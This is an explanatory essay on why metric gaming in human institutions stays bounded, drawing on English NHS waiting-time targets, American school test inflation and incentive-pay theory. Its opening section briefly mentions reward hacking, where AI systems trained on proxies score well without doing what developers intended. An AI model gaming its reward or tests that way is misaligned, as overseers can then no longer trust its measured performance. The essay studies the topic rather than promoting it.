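# What keeps metric gaming in human institutions bounded, and whether it would bound AI

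## What is metric gaming, and what does it mean for it to be bounded?

Metric gaming is raising a measured number in ways that do not serve, or that harm, the goal behind it. For example, around 1970, schools in Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, hired private contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and paid them according to how much each child's test scores rose. The contractors taught the answers to particular questions on the final test, which raises a child's score but teaches the child almost nothing. When an outside evaluator exposed this, the contractors replied that a higher score on that one test was the agreed goal.

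The test score was a proxy, or metric, meaning a measured quantity that stands in for a goal that is harder to measure. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, lists test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare and citation counts for good research. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in English health care, describe using proxies as letting a part stand for the whole. Proxies are still useful, because a ministry that waited for a direct measure of a good education would never judge a school.

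In economists' terms, a principal wants something done and hands the work to an agent, who usually knows more about the work than the principal and may want other things. It helps to add a third role, the overseer, meaning anyone who sets the metric, checks it or acts on it, such as an employer, auditor, regulator or court. A shopkeeper who counts the till is both principal and overseer. In large institutions the overseer is more often another agent, with its own job and record to protect.

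The question matters for AI because developers also train AI systems to maximize proxies, and the systems sometimes score well without doing what the developers meant the score to measure. Researchers call this failure reward hacking. Human institutions have gamed their metrics for a long time without causing a global catastrophe. Whether that record is reassuring about AI depends on what kept the gaming bounded and whether the same limits would hold against a system far more capable of gaming.

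### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Two people stated the problem as a law at almost the same time. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programs, presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) at a conference in Hungary in May 1974. Campbell wrote that the more decision-makers rely on a quantitative social indicator, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more apt it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell described these as two laws, and either effect can occur without the other. A police force can falsify its crime figures without changing how it patrols, or it can report honestly but patrol only where the figures will improve.

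Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal. In his best example, people distrusted Chicago's vote counts but trusted its census figures, even though elaborate precautions protected the vote counts and very few protected the census. Campbell thought they were right. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, while the census figures had until recently decided nothing in politics, so nobody had a reason to tamper with them.

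Goodhart's law came from monetary policy. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the name to one of the papers that Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, gave at its conference in Sydney in July 1975. The law is that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Goodhart recalled in a short account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), that this was a throwaway line based on limited observation. Central banks had each targeted the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily, and by 1975 the chosen measures seemed to have broken down worst.

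Hardly anyone cheated in the British episode behind the remark. Until 1971 a cartel fixed the interest rates at which the main banks lent and took deposits. The spread between the two rates never moved, so economists who fitted equations to those years could not learn what effect it had. A reform that year abolished the cartel and the ceilings on lending. Goodhart (2014) explains in *Competition and Credit Control* that the banks then competed for market share by paying more for deposits while keeping loans cheap. At times the spread turned negative, and a company could profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. Broad money, the official index, grew by about £3.7 billion in six months of 1973, an annual rate of almost 30% and some £1 billion more than officials had forecast. A narrower measure, which had no official standing, stayed close to what the old equations predicted.

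*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2018) draws much the same contrast between the two laws. Campbell was concerned with people who exploit a metric because they have a stake in the result, and Goodhart with an inference that fails when the rules change, whether or not anyone intends it to. Manheim also thinks Campbell had the idea first. The two laws overlap, since a change of rules usually changes what people do, and popular usage has merged them into the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's phrase that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. That phrase is stronger than what either Campbell or Goodhart wrote. Campbell's law has the form "the more, the more" and Goodhart's has "tend to", and neither gives a figure for how far the decay goes.

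A proxy can fail without anyone gaming it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates such failures from those caused by an adversary, and it puts Campbell's law in the adversarial group. Noise alone can make a proxy fail. Suppose a school's score is its true quality plus luck, and that the two vary equally across schools, both following a bell curve. If a school scores 20 points above average, the best estimate is that it is 10 points better than average and the other 10 points are luck, though no school has gamed its score. A gap between score and true quality is therefore weak evidence of gaming until we subtract the part expected from chance.

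### The kinds of gaming

Gaming in the strict sense, where an agent tries to improve the metric at the expense of the goal, takes several forms. They differ most in whether a rule forbids them.

| Kind | Example | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|
| Effort diversion | A school judged on reading and arithmetic cuts its hours of science and art. | Yes |
| Choosing whom to serve | An employment office rated on placements works on the easiest cases and neglects the people who most need help. | Usually |
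| Crowding at a threshold | A school judged on its pass rate gives its extra lessons to pupils a few marks short of a pass. | Yes |
| Holding back | A factory manager who could beat the plan by 20% beats it by 2%, because planners will build next year's plan on this year's output. | Usually |
| Misreporting | A police force leaves a complaint off the books until it has solved the crime. | Seldom, though rules often leave room for judgment |
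| Outright fabrication | A teacher fills in pupils' answer sheets after the test. | No |

Campbell took the examples of the employment office and the police force from earlier field studies. Fabrication is an extreme form of misreporting, in which someone records something that never happened. Like other misreporting, it changes the recorded number but not the performance.

Real cases can fit more than one row. One study Campbell used described burglars who were caught in the act and could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. This raised the police's clearance rate, the share of crimes recorded as solved, but the researcher believed that many of the confessions were false. Campbell described plea bargaining as a semi-legal and mostly harmless custom. When police were also judged by their clearance rate, it added many false solutions to the record and shortened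 the sentences of the burglars who confessed to the most crimes.

People can also game a metric without entering false data. In 2025 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported that managers at Deutsche Bahn, the state-owned railway, had approved cancelling long-distance trains to improve the punctuality figures, which exclude cancelled trains. Logan, in *DB accused of cancelling delayed trains to improve punctuality stats*, gives one of the magazine's examples, a Munich to Hamburg express that the railway cancelled on September 16, citing a staff shortage. According to NPR's *Germany's train service is one of Europe's worst* (2025), the company denied embellishing its data and said the story relied on chat messages between dispatchers, not on the data behind the statistics. That reply does not fully answer the accusation. If the magazine is right, the published percentage was correct by its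 own definition, but passengers were worse off than if their train had run an hour late.

### Four measures of boundedness

Metric gaming is bounded when four things stay limited: how widespread it is, how far the metric departs from the truth, how long the gaming lasts and how much harm it does. Each needs its own measure, because a case can look mild on one and severe on another.

The share of actors who game a metric is the simplest measure to define and probably the hardest to observe. Scandals reveal some of the actors who gamed, but not the total number of actors who could have. The evaluator in Texarkana established what one set of contractors did, but not how many others under similar contracts did the same or taught honestly. A count of those caught also misses those who gamed more carefully and avoided detection.

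To measure the gap between reported and true performance, an investigator needs a second measurement of the same thing, ideally one that nobody has a reason to inflate. The correction for luck applies here too. The gap can be large when few actors game the metric (one clinic that invents its results) or small when nearly all of them do (every school in a country spending a few weeks on practice tests). An average over all actors would hide the difference between these cases.

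Time until correction is the time from when the gaming starts to when someone stops it or changes the metric. The British monetary episode shows roughly how long correction can take, though most of the episode was not gaming. The reform became public in May 1971. Goodhart identified the narrow spread between interest rates as the main cause of the trouble in November 1973, and by the end of that year the Bank had a new control that penalized banks for bidding for extra deposits. The correction took about two and a half years, even though expert staff were watching the numbers and no one was trying to hide them.

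The last question is whether the metric still does more good than harm. The fair comparison is with having no metric, or with the next best one, since every metric is imperfect. Neth works through a small model of this, adapted from one by the computer scientists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. The overseer measures one quantity, *x*, nobody measures a second, *y*, and the true value of a situation is *x* + *y*. Resources are limited, so 2^*x* + 2^*y* cannot exceed 20, and neither quantity can fall below zero. The highest attainable value is about 6.64, reached when *x* and *y* are each about 3.32.

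An agent who cares only about *x* will take every resource away from *y*, ending with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at zero, a total of about 4.25. That is worse than starting with 3 of each, a total of 6, but slightly better than starting with 2 of each, a total of 4. The same metric, pursued just as single-mindedly, can therefore do harm or slight good depending on how well things stood beforehand.

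The outcome also depends heavily on how low the unmeasured things can go. In the second case, as Neth points out, the agent stops doing damage only because *y* can fall no further. If the floor were minus 10 instead of zero, the agent would give up ten more units of *y* to gain about 0.07 of *x*, for a total near minus 5.7. The model includes no uncertainty, and it describes where relentless maximizing ends but not how quickly an agent gets there. Most human agents presumably stop well short of that point.

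Campbell's gravest example is the "body count" of the Vietnam War. The American military had adopted it as a more conservative and verifiable replacement for inflated estimates of enemy dead. Superiors then judged units by it, and having bodies to count became a goal in itself. Campbell held it partly responsible for the massacre of civilians at My Lai. By the fourth measure, this is about as bad as a metric's effects can get, regardless of what share of units was involved.

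### When gaming pays

A simple condition, which goes back to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment*, gives a first idea of when an agent will game. Gaming does not pay when the chance of being caught times the penalty exceeds the gain:

chance of being caught × penalty > gain

Suppose a manager can collect an extra £10,000 bonus by misreporting. If the chance of being caught is 5% and the penalty is £100,000, the expected penalty is £5,000, so misreporting pays. If better audits raise the chance to 15%, the expected penalty rises to £15,000 and misreporting no longer pays. The employer could instead keep the original audits and either raise the penalty above £200,000 or cut the bonus to £4,000.

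A manager who owns £150,000 cannot pay a £200,000 fine, so the chance of being caught must rise to nearly 7% before a fine alone can deter. This limits how much money can be saved by raising the penalty instead of auditing more, even though audits cost money every year and a threat costs little until someone has to carry it out. Manheim adds that law enforcement works less well when offenders often escape punishment, which also counts against relying on rare, severe penalties.

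The condition shows when a calculating agent would gain from gaming, but it doesn't predict how many people will do it. Many people stay honest when they would gain by cheating, and some cheat when they wouldn't. The condition also can't explain what limits most of the gaming in the table above, because that gaming breaks no rule. A school that drops art to drill arithmetic, for example, faces no penalty, however likely it is to be caught. Anything that limits lawful gaming must reduce the gain or make gaming unattractive in some way other than punishment.

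The chance of being caught also depends on how much the overseer wants to know, but the formula takes the overseer's vigilance as given. In *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart observed that authorities who have set a target often want to show that they have met it, so they may hold back when they see the people they regulate manipulating the result.

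## How much gaming do high-stakes targets produce?

English health care in the early 2000s comes close to an experiment on this question. The government in London tied managers' jobs to a few waiting-time targets, while the governments of Scotland and Wales set similar targets but did little to enforce them, and economists later compared the results. American school testing is a good second case because pupils often also take another test whose scores teachers have no reason to inflate.

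### English hospitals and ambulances under star ratings

In England's National Health Service (NHS), public bodies called trusts run the hospitals and ambulance services. From 2001 the government rated every hospital trust each year from zero to three stars, and in 2002 it began rating ambulance trusts too. The ratings depended mainly on a few "key targets", most of them about waiting. Newspapers and television reported the results. In the first year the health secretary called the 12 zero-star hospitals the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs (Bevan and Hamblin 2009, *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*). At one zero-star hospital, nurses asked for changing rooms because people were accosting them in the street when they wore their uniforms.

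Reported performance improved fast. Bevan and Hood report that 23% of emergency department patients stayed longer than four hours in 2002, but only 5.3% did in the spring of 2004. Ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes. Three trusts met this target in the year before ratings, and 26 out of 31 did by 2004/05. By March 2003, English hospitals reported almost nobody waiting more than a year for admission, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland and 22% in Northern Ireland.

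Much of this data came from the trusts whose ratings depended on it. Officially, 96% of emergency patients in 2004/05 left the department within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey said they had left within that time. Patients misjudge times and some hospitals had poor recording systems, so gaming may not explain the whole 19-point gap. The survey figure had also risen from 69% two years earlier, which hospitals could not have achieved by editing their own records.

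Gaming was easier to detect in ambulance response times. The number of calls at each response time should decline fairly smoothly after the peak, with somewhat fewer in the ninth minute than in the eighth. In some trusts it jumped at eight minutes and then dropped, much as marks on New York's Regents exams bunched at the pass mark. The inspectorate, the Commission for Health Improvement, fitted a line to the calls that took between seven and eight minutes, extended it by one minute and compared it with the recorded calls. It concluded that staff in about a third of trusts had "corrected" the times of late arrivals to meet the eight-minute target. One trust had a spike at every whole minute, but only because its staff often rounded times to the nearest minute.

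By the Commission's estimate, the most dramatic corrections to response times improved a trust's performance by at most 6%, while total gains, real and reported, reached as much as 20%. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that most of the improvement was substantial. But the estimate covers only edited times, and each trust also decided which calls counted as life-threatening. The share ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Staff at many trusts alleged that control rooms chose the category to suit the ambulance's arrival time, but the Commission found hard evidence of this only once. Less urgent calls, which had no eight-minute target, hardly got faster.

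Some hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when officials measured performance. Some left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, so those ambulances couldn't respond to other emergencies. The worst documented harm came from a target for new eye appointments. One major hospital met it by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

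Bevan and Hood estimate that between 7% and 33% of organizations gamed their targets. The 33% is the ambulance finding. The 7% matches spot checks in which auditors visited 41 trusts and found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. The auditors found errors of some kind at 19, so many of the errors were probably careless. The range is a rough guide at best, since each inquiry covered a different kind of gaming and none covered every kind.

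### Overseers with reasons not to look

Investigators found most of this evidence by accident. Nobody audited the performance data systematically, although Bevan and Hood note that English health care had many inspectors and auditors. Bevan and Hood suspect a game of "Nelson's eye", named after the admiral who is said to have put a telescope to his blind eye to avoid seeing an order to retreat. Ministers had promised shorter waits and wanted to announce them, which gave them the motive for not looking that Goodhart described.

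Bevan and Hood draw a comparison with Soviet industry, where the ministries that supervised factories depended on the same output figures as the factory directors. The ministries therefore deliberately overlooked gaming and sometimes encouraged it. Directors held back output and neglected quality because the plan counted quantity. Yet the system lasted about 60 years, industrialized a backward economy and rebuilt it after a world war, so it produced a great deal of what the planners measured despite endemic gaming.

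Bevan and Hood warn that unchecked gaming could make the English system degenerate as the Soviet one did. This goes further than their evidence, because star ratings lasted only five years and the Soviet economy had many other weaknesses. England also had people outside the chain of command who could check for themselves, including inspectors, auditors, a parliamentary committee and the patients who answered surveys. They supplied nearly all the evidence of gaming above.

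### How much of the improvement was real

*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) tested the hospital targets by comparing England with Scotland. The two countries had the same health policy until 1999, after which only England adopted the harsh regime. The paper subtracted the change in Scotland from the change in England to remove the effect of anything that influenced both equally. By this measure, the targets cut the wait for planned treatment by 13 days on average and by 55 days at the 90th percentile. Patients with the shortest waits waited about a day longer.

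English hospitals also admitted 11% more patients for planned treatment than they otherwise would have, without admitting fewer emergencies. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell relative to Scotland. Among heart-attack patients, whose death rate averaged 15.8%, the fall was 2.1 percentage points.

The same researchers compared English hospitals by the share of waiting patients whose wait would exceed the target unless they were treated within the quarter. When that share rose by one percentage point, an average hospital treated about 40 more patients in the quarter. It also removed about 14 more from the list and suspended about 8 more, whose waiting time then stopped counting. Hospitals therefore removed or suspended roughly one extra patient for every two extra they treated. Propper and colleagues think this was either better list-keeping or too small to affect patients' health overall.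 They concede that their death rates cover only treated patients, so anyone wrongly removed and never treated would be missing from them.

*Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (Kelman and Friedman) examined the four-hour target using data from all 155 English hospital trusts. It found dramatic improvements between 2003 and 2006 and no evidence of the side effects that critics had predicted. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) did find a side effect, which was that doctors admitted more patients to wards. Many of these admissions seem to have served only to stop the four-hour clock, since the patients used hardly any further hospital resources. The extra admissions raised government payments to hospitals for ward care by about 5%.

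Gruber and colleagues had no comparison country and no waiting times from before the target, so they inferred its effect from a spike in emergency department departures at four hours. They estimated how departure times would have been distributed without the spike and attributed the difference to the target. Affected patients left 21 minutes sooner on average, and those whom staff had moved from just after the limit to just before it left 59 minutes sooner. Deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among affected patients, and the reduction was still 3% a year after the visit.

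The mortality result assumes that patients hurried through were no sicker or healthier than comparable patients, which the researchers checked against the characteristics they could observe. They also asked whether faster care or extra admissions saved the lives. The target shortened waits by different amounts for patients of different severity but raised their chance of admission about equally, and the effect on deaths varied with severity. Differences in ward crowding changed admissions but hardly changed waits or deaths. Both patterns suggest that faster care saved the lives. Spikes in recorded waits look much the same whether staff hurried or merely edited the recorded times, but editing the times would not have kept patients alive, so the mortality result helps distinguish the two.

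LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure*, a summary of Bevan's research, describes how Scotland later matched English performance by adopting England's approach and holding its hospitals more firmly to their targets.

### Paying hospitals to take patients off the list

Waiting lists are again a test of an English government. The current list counts referrals, not people, and a referral can leave it without treatment. NHS England's *Unreported Removals Summary* (2026) gives innocent reasons, such as a patient who misses a first appointment. Hospitals also "validate" their lists, checking for duplicates and for patients who no longer need care. Officials publish no direct count of these unreported removals by cause and work out the total by subtraction:

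unreported removals = opening list + new referrals − completed cases − closing list

In 2025, NHS England began paying hospitals to remove more patients from their waiting lists through validation. Ministers confirmed a payment of £33 for each removal above an agreed baseline and a total of £32.5 million in 2025/26, according to answers collected by Andrew (2026), the opposition's health spokesman, in a letter to the statistics regulator. If all the money was paid at that rate, it covered almost a million extra removals. HSJ, a trade journal for health managers, found three trusts that had each received more than £1 million (*NHSE pays three trusts £1m each to remove patients from waiting lists*).

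The health department denied massaging the list, saying in Healthcare Management's *Government denies massaging NHS waiting lists* that more than 85% of removals follow from care given to patients. That figure is correct, but the remaining removals are numerous enough to matter. Smyth (2026), a health minister, reported that 21.8 million referrals left the list in 2025/26, of which 3.18 million were unreported removals. The list shrank by only a few hundred thousand over a longer period, so a modest rise in unreported removals could account for much of the fall.

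Sky News' *Nearly one fifth of improvement to hospital waiting list under Labour* estimates the effect of extra removals from the list during the government's first 18 months. The list fell by 330,000, but would have fallen by only 110,000 if removals had stayed at their earlier level. By that measure, extra removals explain two-thirds of the fall. Sky's headline figure of 17% can also be right, because it measures their share of the whole swing from a growing list to a shrinking one, and most of that swing came from extra treatment.

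The national target for March 2026 was for 65% of patients on the NHS waiting list to have waited less than 18 weeks. The NHS met it, but HSJ's *Elective target hit after spike in 'unreported removals'* reported experts' view that a record spike in removals from the list produced most of that month's improvement. Nuffield Trust's *Waiting list progress stalls after NHS 'sprint'* (2026) reported that the list then grew in April.

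A surge just before a deadline could come from gaming or from honest hurry. Removing duplicates makes the metric more accurate, while removing people who still need an operation makes it less accurate. Someone would have to follow up the people removed to tell which had happened. In June 2026 the department told Parliament that it did not centrally hold even the number of removals made through validation, although the government pays for each one.

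### Test scores and the second test

In the Texarkana case, an evaluator had to catch the contractors teaching the answers, but a second test can reveal inflated scores even when nobody is caught. If pupils have learned more mathematics, they should also do better on a different mathematics test. The usual second test is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which the US government gives to samples of pupils. No teacher or school gains anything from a high NAEP score, and teachers cannot drill the questions.

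Kentucky began rewarding and penalizing schools for their scores on a new state test in the early 1990s. *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) compared gains on that test with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), measuring both in standard deviations. In two years, fourth-grade reading scores on the state test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the original group to above roughly three-quarters of it. Reading scores on NAEP did not rise. Mathematics scores rose on both tests, but the gains on the state test were between three and four times as large.

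*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) found that gains on the Texas test were generally several times the gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Score inflation also hid a problem that the testing was supposed to expose. On the state test, the gap between white pupils and pupils of color appeared to be closing quickly, but on NAEP it was large and growing slightly.

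Scores can rise more on a state test than on NAEP without any cheating. State tests follow the state's curriculum, and good teaching of that curriculum might raise NAEP scores only a little. Pupils may also try harder when a test matters. Jacob (2005), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, examined these explanations in Chicago, which in 1996 began holding back pupils with low scores and putting weak schools on probation. Scores on the district's test rose sharply, but the policy did not raise younger pupils' scores on a low-stakes state test. Jacob analyzed the results question by question and found that the gains came from skills specific to the test and from greater effort. Teachers also moved more pupils into special education and spent less time on science and social studies, where low scores carried no penalty.

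Outright cheating is harder to count because teachers who alter answer sheets do so in private. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, found a way to count it using Chicago's records of individual answers. They looked for two signs in each classroom. The first was a jump in scores followed by poor results the next year, when the pupils had moved on to another teacher. The second was a suspicious pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same run of answers, or pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

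Suspicious answers and a leap in scores followed by a fall can each occur innocently, but in honest classrooms there is little reason for one to make the other more likely. Suppose 5% of classrooms with ordinary score changes have suspicious answers. If 25% of classrooms with a leap and a fall have them too, cheating probably accounts for the extra 20 percentage points. Jacob and Levitt used this reasoning to estimate that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4% to 5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. The method misses milder cheating, such as giving a class extra time. The rate of cheating also responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

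The school district then let the two economists test their method. In 2002 it retested about 120 classrooms under supervision, including some the economists did not suspect. Scores in the suspected classrooms dropped by more than a full grade level on average, while classes with good teachers and no suspicious answers kept their gains.

### The two cases on the four measures

| Measure | English health targets | American school tests |
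|---|---|---|
| Share who gamed | 7% to 33% of organizations, by a rough estimate | At least 4% to 5% of Chicago classrooms for cheating; probably far more for drilling to the test |
| Gap between metric and truth | At most 6% from edited ambulance times; up to 19 points in emergency departments | From most of the reported gain to all of it |
| Time until correction | More than three years in some trusts | About six years in Kentucky |
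| Harm | At least 25 people blinded, but shorter waits and probably fewer deaths | Misleading scores and less science teaching, with some real gains in mathematics |

Most of the score inflation in schools must have come from teachers who broke no rules but prepared their pupils for one particular test. Even if one classroom in twenty altered its answers, that cheating could not raise a whole state's average by three-quarters of a standard deviation. English hospitals and ambulance services may have misreported more often, but their figures stayed closer to the truth. An ambulance arrives at a definite time, so a clerk can take a minute off the record but can hardly make a slow service look fast. A test samples only a few dozen questions from a whole subject, which leaves far more room to raise scores without teaching pupils more of the subject.

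Correction was slow in both cases, and exposing the gaming did not always stop it. Kentucky dropped its test in 1998, after six years, and replaced it with another high-stakes test. Inspectors had identified the Wiltshire ambulance service as one of the worst offenders, but Bevan and Hamblin report that its control room was still altering response times up to three years later. It did so for nearly 600 of the most urgent calls between April 2005 and July 2006.

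The English targets compare well on harm with what Scotland and Wales had at the time, at least for the outcomes researchers could measure. The evidence on school tests is less clear. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (Dee and Jacob, 2011) found that the federal law, which spread high-stakes testing across the United States, raised fourth-graders' mathematics scores on NAEP by a little over a fifth of a standard deviation, but it found no such gain in reading.

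## Why do most employers tie so little pay to a metric?

Few employees have targets as sharp as those of English hospital managers or Chicago teachers. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *What types of nonproduction bonuses are available to workers?* covers bonuses that aren't tied by a formula to a worker's own output. About half of private-sector workers could receive one in March 2026, but these bonuses made up only 2.9% of total compensation. ADP Research's *The disappearing annual bonus* (2025) used payroll data on some 12 million workers and found that fewer than 40% received any bonus in 2024 and that the median payment was $1,786.

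Neither figure includes sales commissions. *Pay for Performance and Compensation Inequality* (Gittleman and Pierce, 2012) also counts commissions and piece rates, and finds that 42% of private-sector hours in 2010 were in jobs with some performance pay. The share falls by nearly half if we exclude bonuses that have little to do with performance, such as a reward for recruiting a friend. In some European countries, only 10% to 15% of employees have incentive pay, according to *Paying for Performance* (Freeman, Lucifora and colleagues).

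These low figures puzzled economists, whose standard theory was that an employer who can measure output should pay for it. The usual explanation was that workers dislike the risk of pay that swings with luck, so an employer with a noisy measure should rely on it less. But many employers pay a fixed wage even when they have a good measure and workers would respond strongly to incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained this by noting that most jobs involve several tasks, and that paying for one draws effort away from the others.

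### A worker with two tasks

Suppose a worker adds effort *x*₁ to a task the employer can measure and *x*₂ to a task the employer can't. Both start from the effort the worker would make on a fixed wage, which is above zero because most people will do some work without a bonus. A negative *x*₂ therefore means that the worker neglects something they used to do. The extra effort costs the worker

½*x*₁² + ½*x*₂² + γ*x*₁*x*₂

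where γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the tasks compete. With a high γ, work on one task makes work on the other much more tiring.

The employer pays β for each unit of *x*₁. The worker adjusts each kind of effort until a little more would cost as much as it earns, which gives two equations:

β = *x*₁ + γ*x*₂

0 = *x*₂ + γ*x*₁

From the second equation, *x*₂ = −γ*x*₁. Putting this into the first gives

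*x*₁ = β / (1 − γ²) and *x*₂ = −γβ / (1 − γ²)

Each extra unit of measured work therefore costs the employer γ units of unmeasured work, whatever the rate of pay. If the two tasks are worth *b*₁ and *b*₂ per unit to the employer, a unit of measured work is really worth *b*₁ − γ*b*₂. The employer must also cover the worker's cost of effort, since otherwise the worker would take another job. After subtracting that cost, the employer's net gain is

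[β(*b*₁ − γ*b*₂) − ½β²] / (1 − γ²)

If the worker doesn't mind risk, this is highest when β = *b*₁ − γ*b*₂. The table shows the results when γ is 0.5 and *b*₁ is 1.

| Rate of pay (β) | Measured effort (*x*₁) | Unmeasured effort (*x*₂) | Net gain if *b*₂ = 1 | Net gain if *b*₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| 1 | 1.33 | −0.67 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 1.5 | 2 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

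If the unmeasured task had no value, the best rate would be 1. When the two tasks are equally valuable, the best rate is 0.5, and a rate of 1 does no better than no incentive at all. An employer who looked only at the metric wouldn't see this, because doubling the rate from 0.5 to 1 also doubles the measured effort. When the unmeasured task is worth twice as much as the measured one, each extra unit of measured work reduces unmeasured work by half a unit, which cancels the gain. The best rate is therefore zero, even if the employer measures *x*₁ perfectly.

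Risk lowers the rate further. If *r* is the worker's dislike of risk and σ² is the variance of the error in the measure, Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula gives

β = (*b*₁ − γ*b*₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(1 − γ²))

With *r*σ² equal to 1, the best rate for equally valuable tasks falls from 0.5 to about 0.29. A neglected second task can reduce a worthwhile incentive to zero, whereas noise and risk can only shrink it. The result also depends on the tasks competing for effort. If work on one made the other easier, γ would be negative and the employer should pay more than *b*₁ for measured work.

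Holmstrom and Milgrom use the model to explain why homeowners rarely offer a builder a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. With such a bonus, a builder who can shift attention freely would put all of it into speed and none into care or helpful advice. Commercial building contracts often do include such bonuses, perhaps because commercial buyers can specify and check quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that another explanation is plausible: homeowners often change the design midway, which would void the deadline.

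### Other ways to protect the unmeasured work

Many employers rely on a supervisor's judgment. Nearly two-thirds of the companies in a sample studied by Murphy and Oyer in 2003 based bonuses partly on subjective assessments, according to *Objective versus Subjective Performance Indicators in Incentive Contracts*. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, cite Lincoln Electric, a welding-equipment maker famous for its piece rates. In a typical year, half of a worker's pay there came from a bonus based on managers' assessments of qualities such as cooperation and dependability.

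In the model of Baker and colleagues, effort moves the metric more on some days than on others, and only the worker knows which days those are. If the bonus depends only on the metric, the best bonus is 1 / (1 + *v*), where *v* is the variance of the effect of effort on the metric. The best bonus would be 1 if the metric were undistorted, so if *v* is 3, the bonus should be a quarter as large. A supervisor who can see what the worker contributed could reward that instead.

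But no court can enforce a promise to reward good judgment or cooperation, so the firm can save money by claiming that the worker did badly. The worker will trust the promise only if the firm would lose more from a damaged reputation than it would save. Suppose the firm discounts future profits at 10% a year and owes a £5,000 bonus. Keeping its word pays only if workers' trust adds at least £500 a year to profit. Better metrics can therefore undermine subjective bonuses. If a firm could do almost as well by paying on the metric alone, it would lose little by breaking its promise, and workers would have no reason to believe it.

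An employer can also put the tasks into separate jobs. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of job design, one worker should do the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and another should do the rest, with weak ones. This works only if the tasks can be divided between workers. An employer can't make one worker responsible for the speed of a production line and another for the quality of the same products. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, propose a different remedy for companies that want both profit and social impact. Investors can appoint a manager who cares more about impact than they do, and then reward profit strongly without causing the manager to neglect impact.

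Employers who can't tie pay to good work can still forbid some of the activities that take time away from it. Many offices ban personal phone calls, for instance, because a ban is easier to enforce than a limit of 2% of working time. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that bureaucracies have some of their rigid rules because they employ many people whose performance is hard to measure. A salesperson on commission needs fewer such rules, because they lose income when they spend working time on personal business.

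### Keeping the formula uncertain

Another defense is to hide how the metrics will count. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they didn't know which parts the examiners would test. Bevan and Hood similarly proposed in 2004 that officials add more randomness to how they assessed English hospitals.

For example, a teacher might have ten hours to divide between reading and arithmetic, and a coin toss after the term decides which subject earns £100 an hour. Spending all ten hours on reading earns either £1,000 or nothing, while five hours on each earns £500 for certain. The average is the same, so a teacher who dislikes risk will split the time. A teacher who doesn't mind risk and finds reading slightly easier to teach will still spend all ten hours on it.

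Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyze a model in which only the worker knows which of two tasks is easier. Under any published formula of the simple kind they consider, at least one type of worker neglects one task altogether. Choosing randomly between two formulas can lead workers to balance their effort, but the employer has to pay them more to make up for the risk. The extra pay is worthwhile only if workers dislike risk enough and the employer needs both tasks done. In an earlier version of the paper (2014), they also analyze the case where the employer chooses the formula after seeing the results. This strengthens the incentive to balance effort, because the more a worker favors one task, the less likely the employer is to reward that task.

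Hiding which measures will determine pay has a limit, because a random formula can only choose among things that somebody measures. If teachers don't know whether reading or arithmetic scores will count, they have a reason not to neglect arithmetic for reading. But they could still neglect students' curiosity in favor of both, because nobody measures it.

### Do employers behave this way?

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite several patterns that fit their theory. Companies such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants at the time and franchised the rest. A franchisee owned the business and kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit incentive pay. The theory explains this difference because a franchisee who let the restaurant decline would bear the loss, but a salaried manager would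 not. In the electronics industry, the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff or used independent agents was how hard individual sales were to measure.

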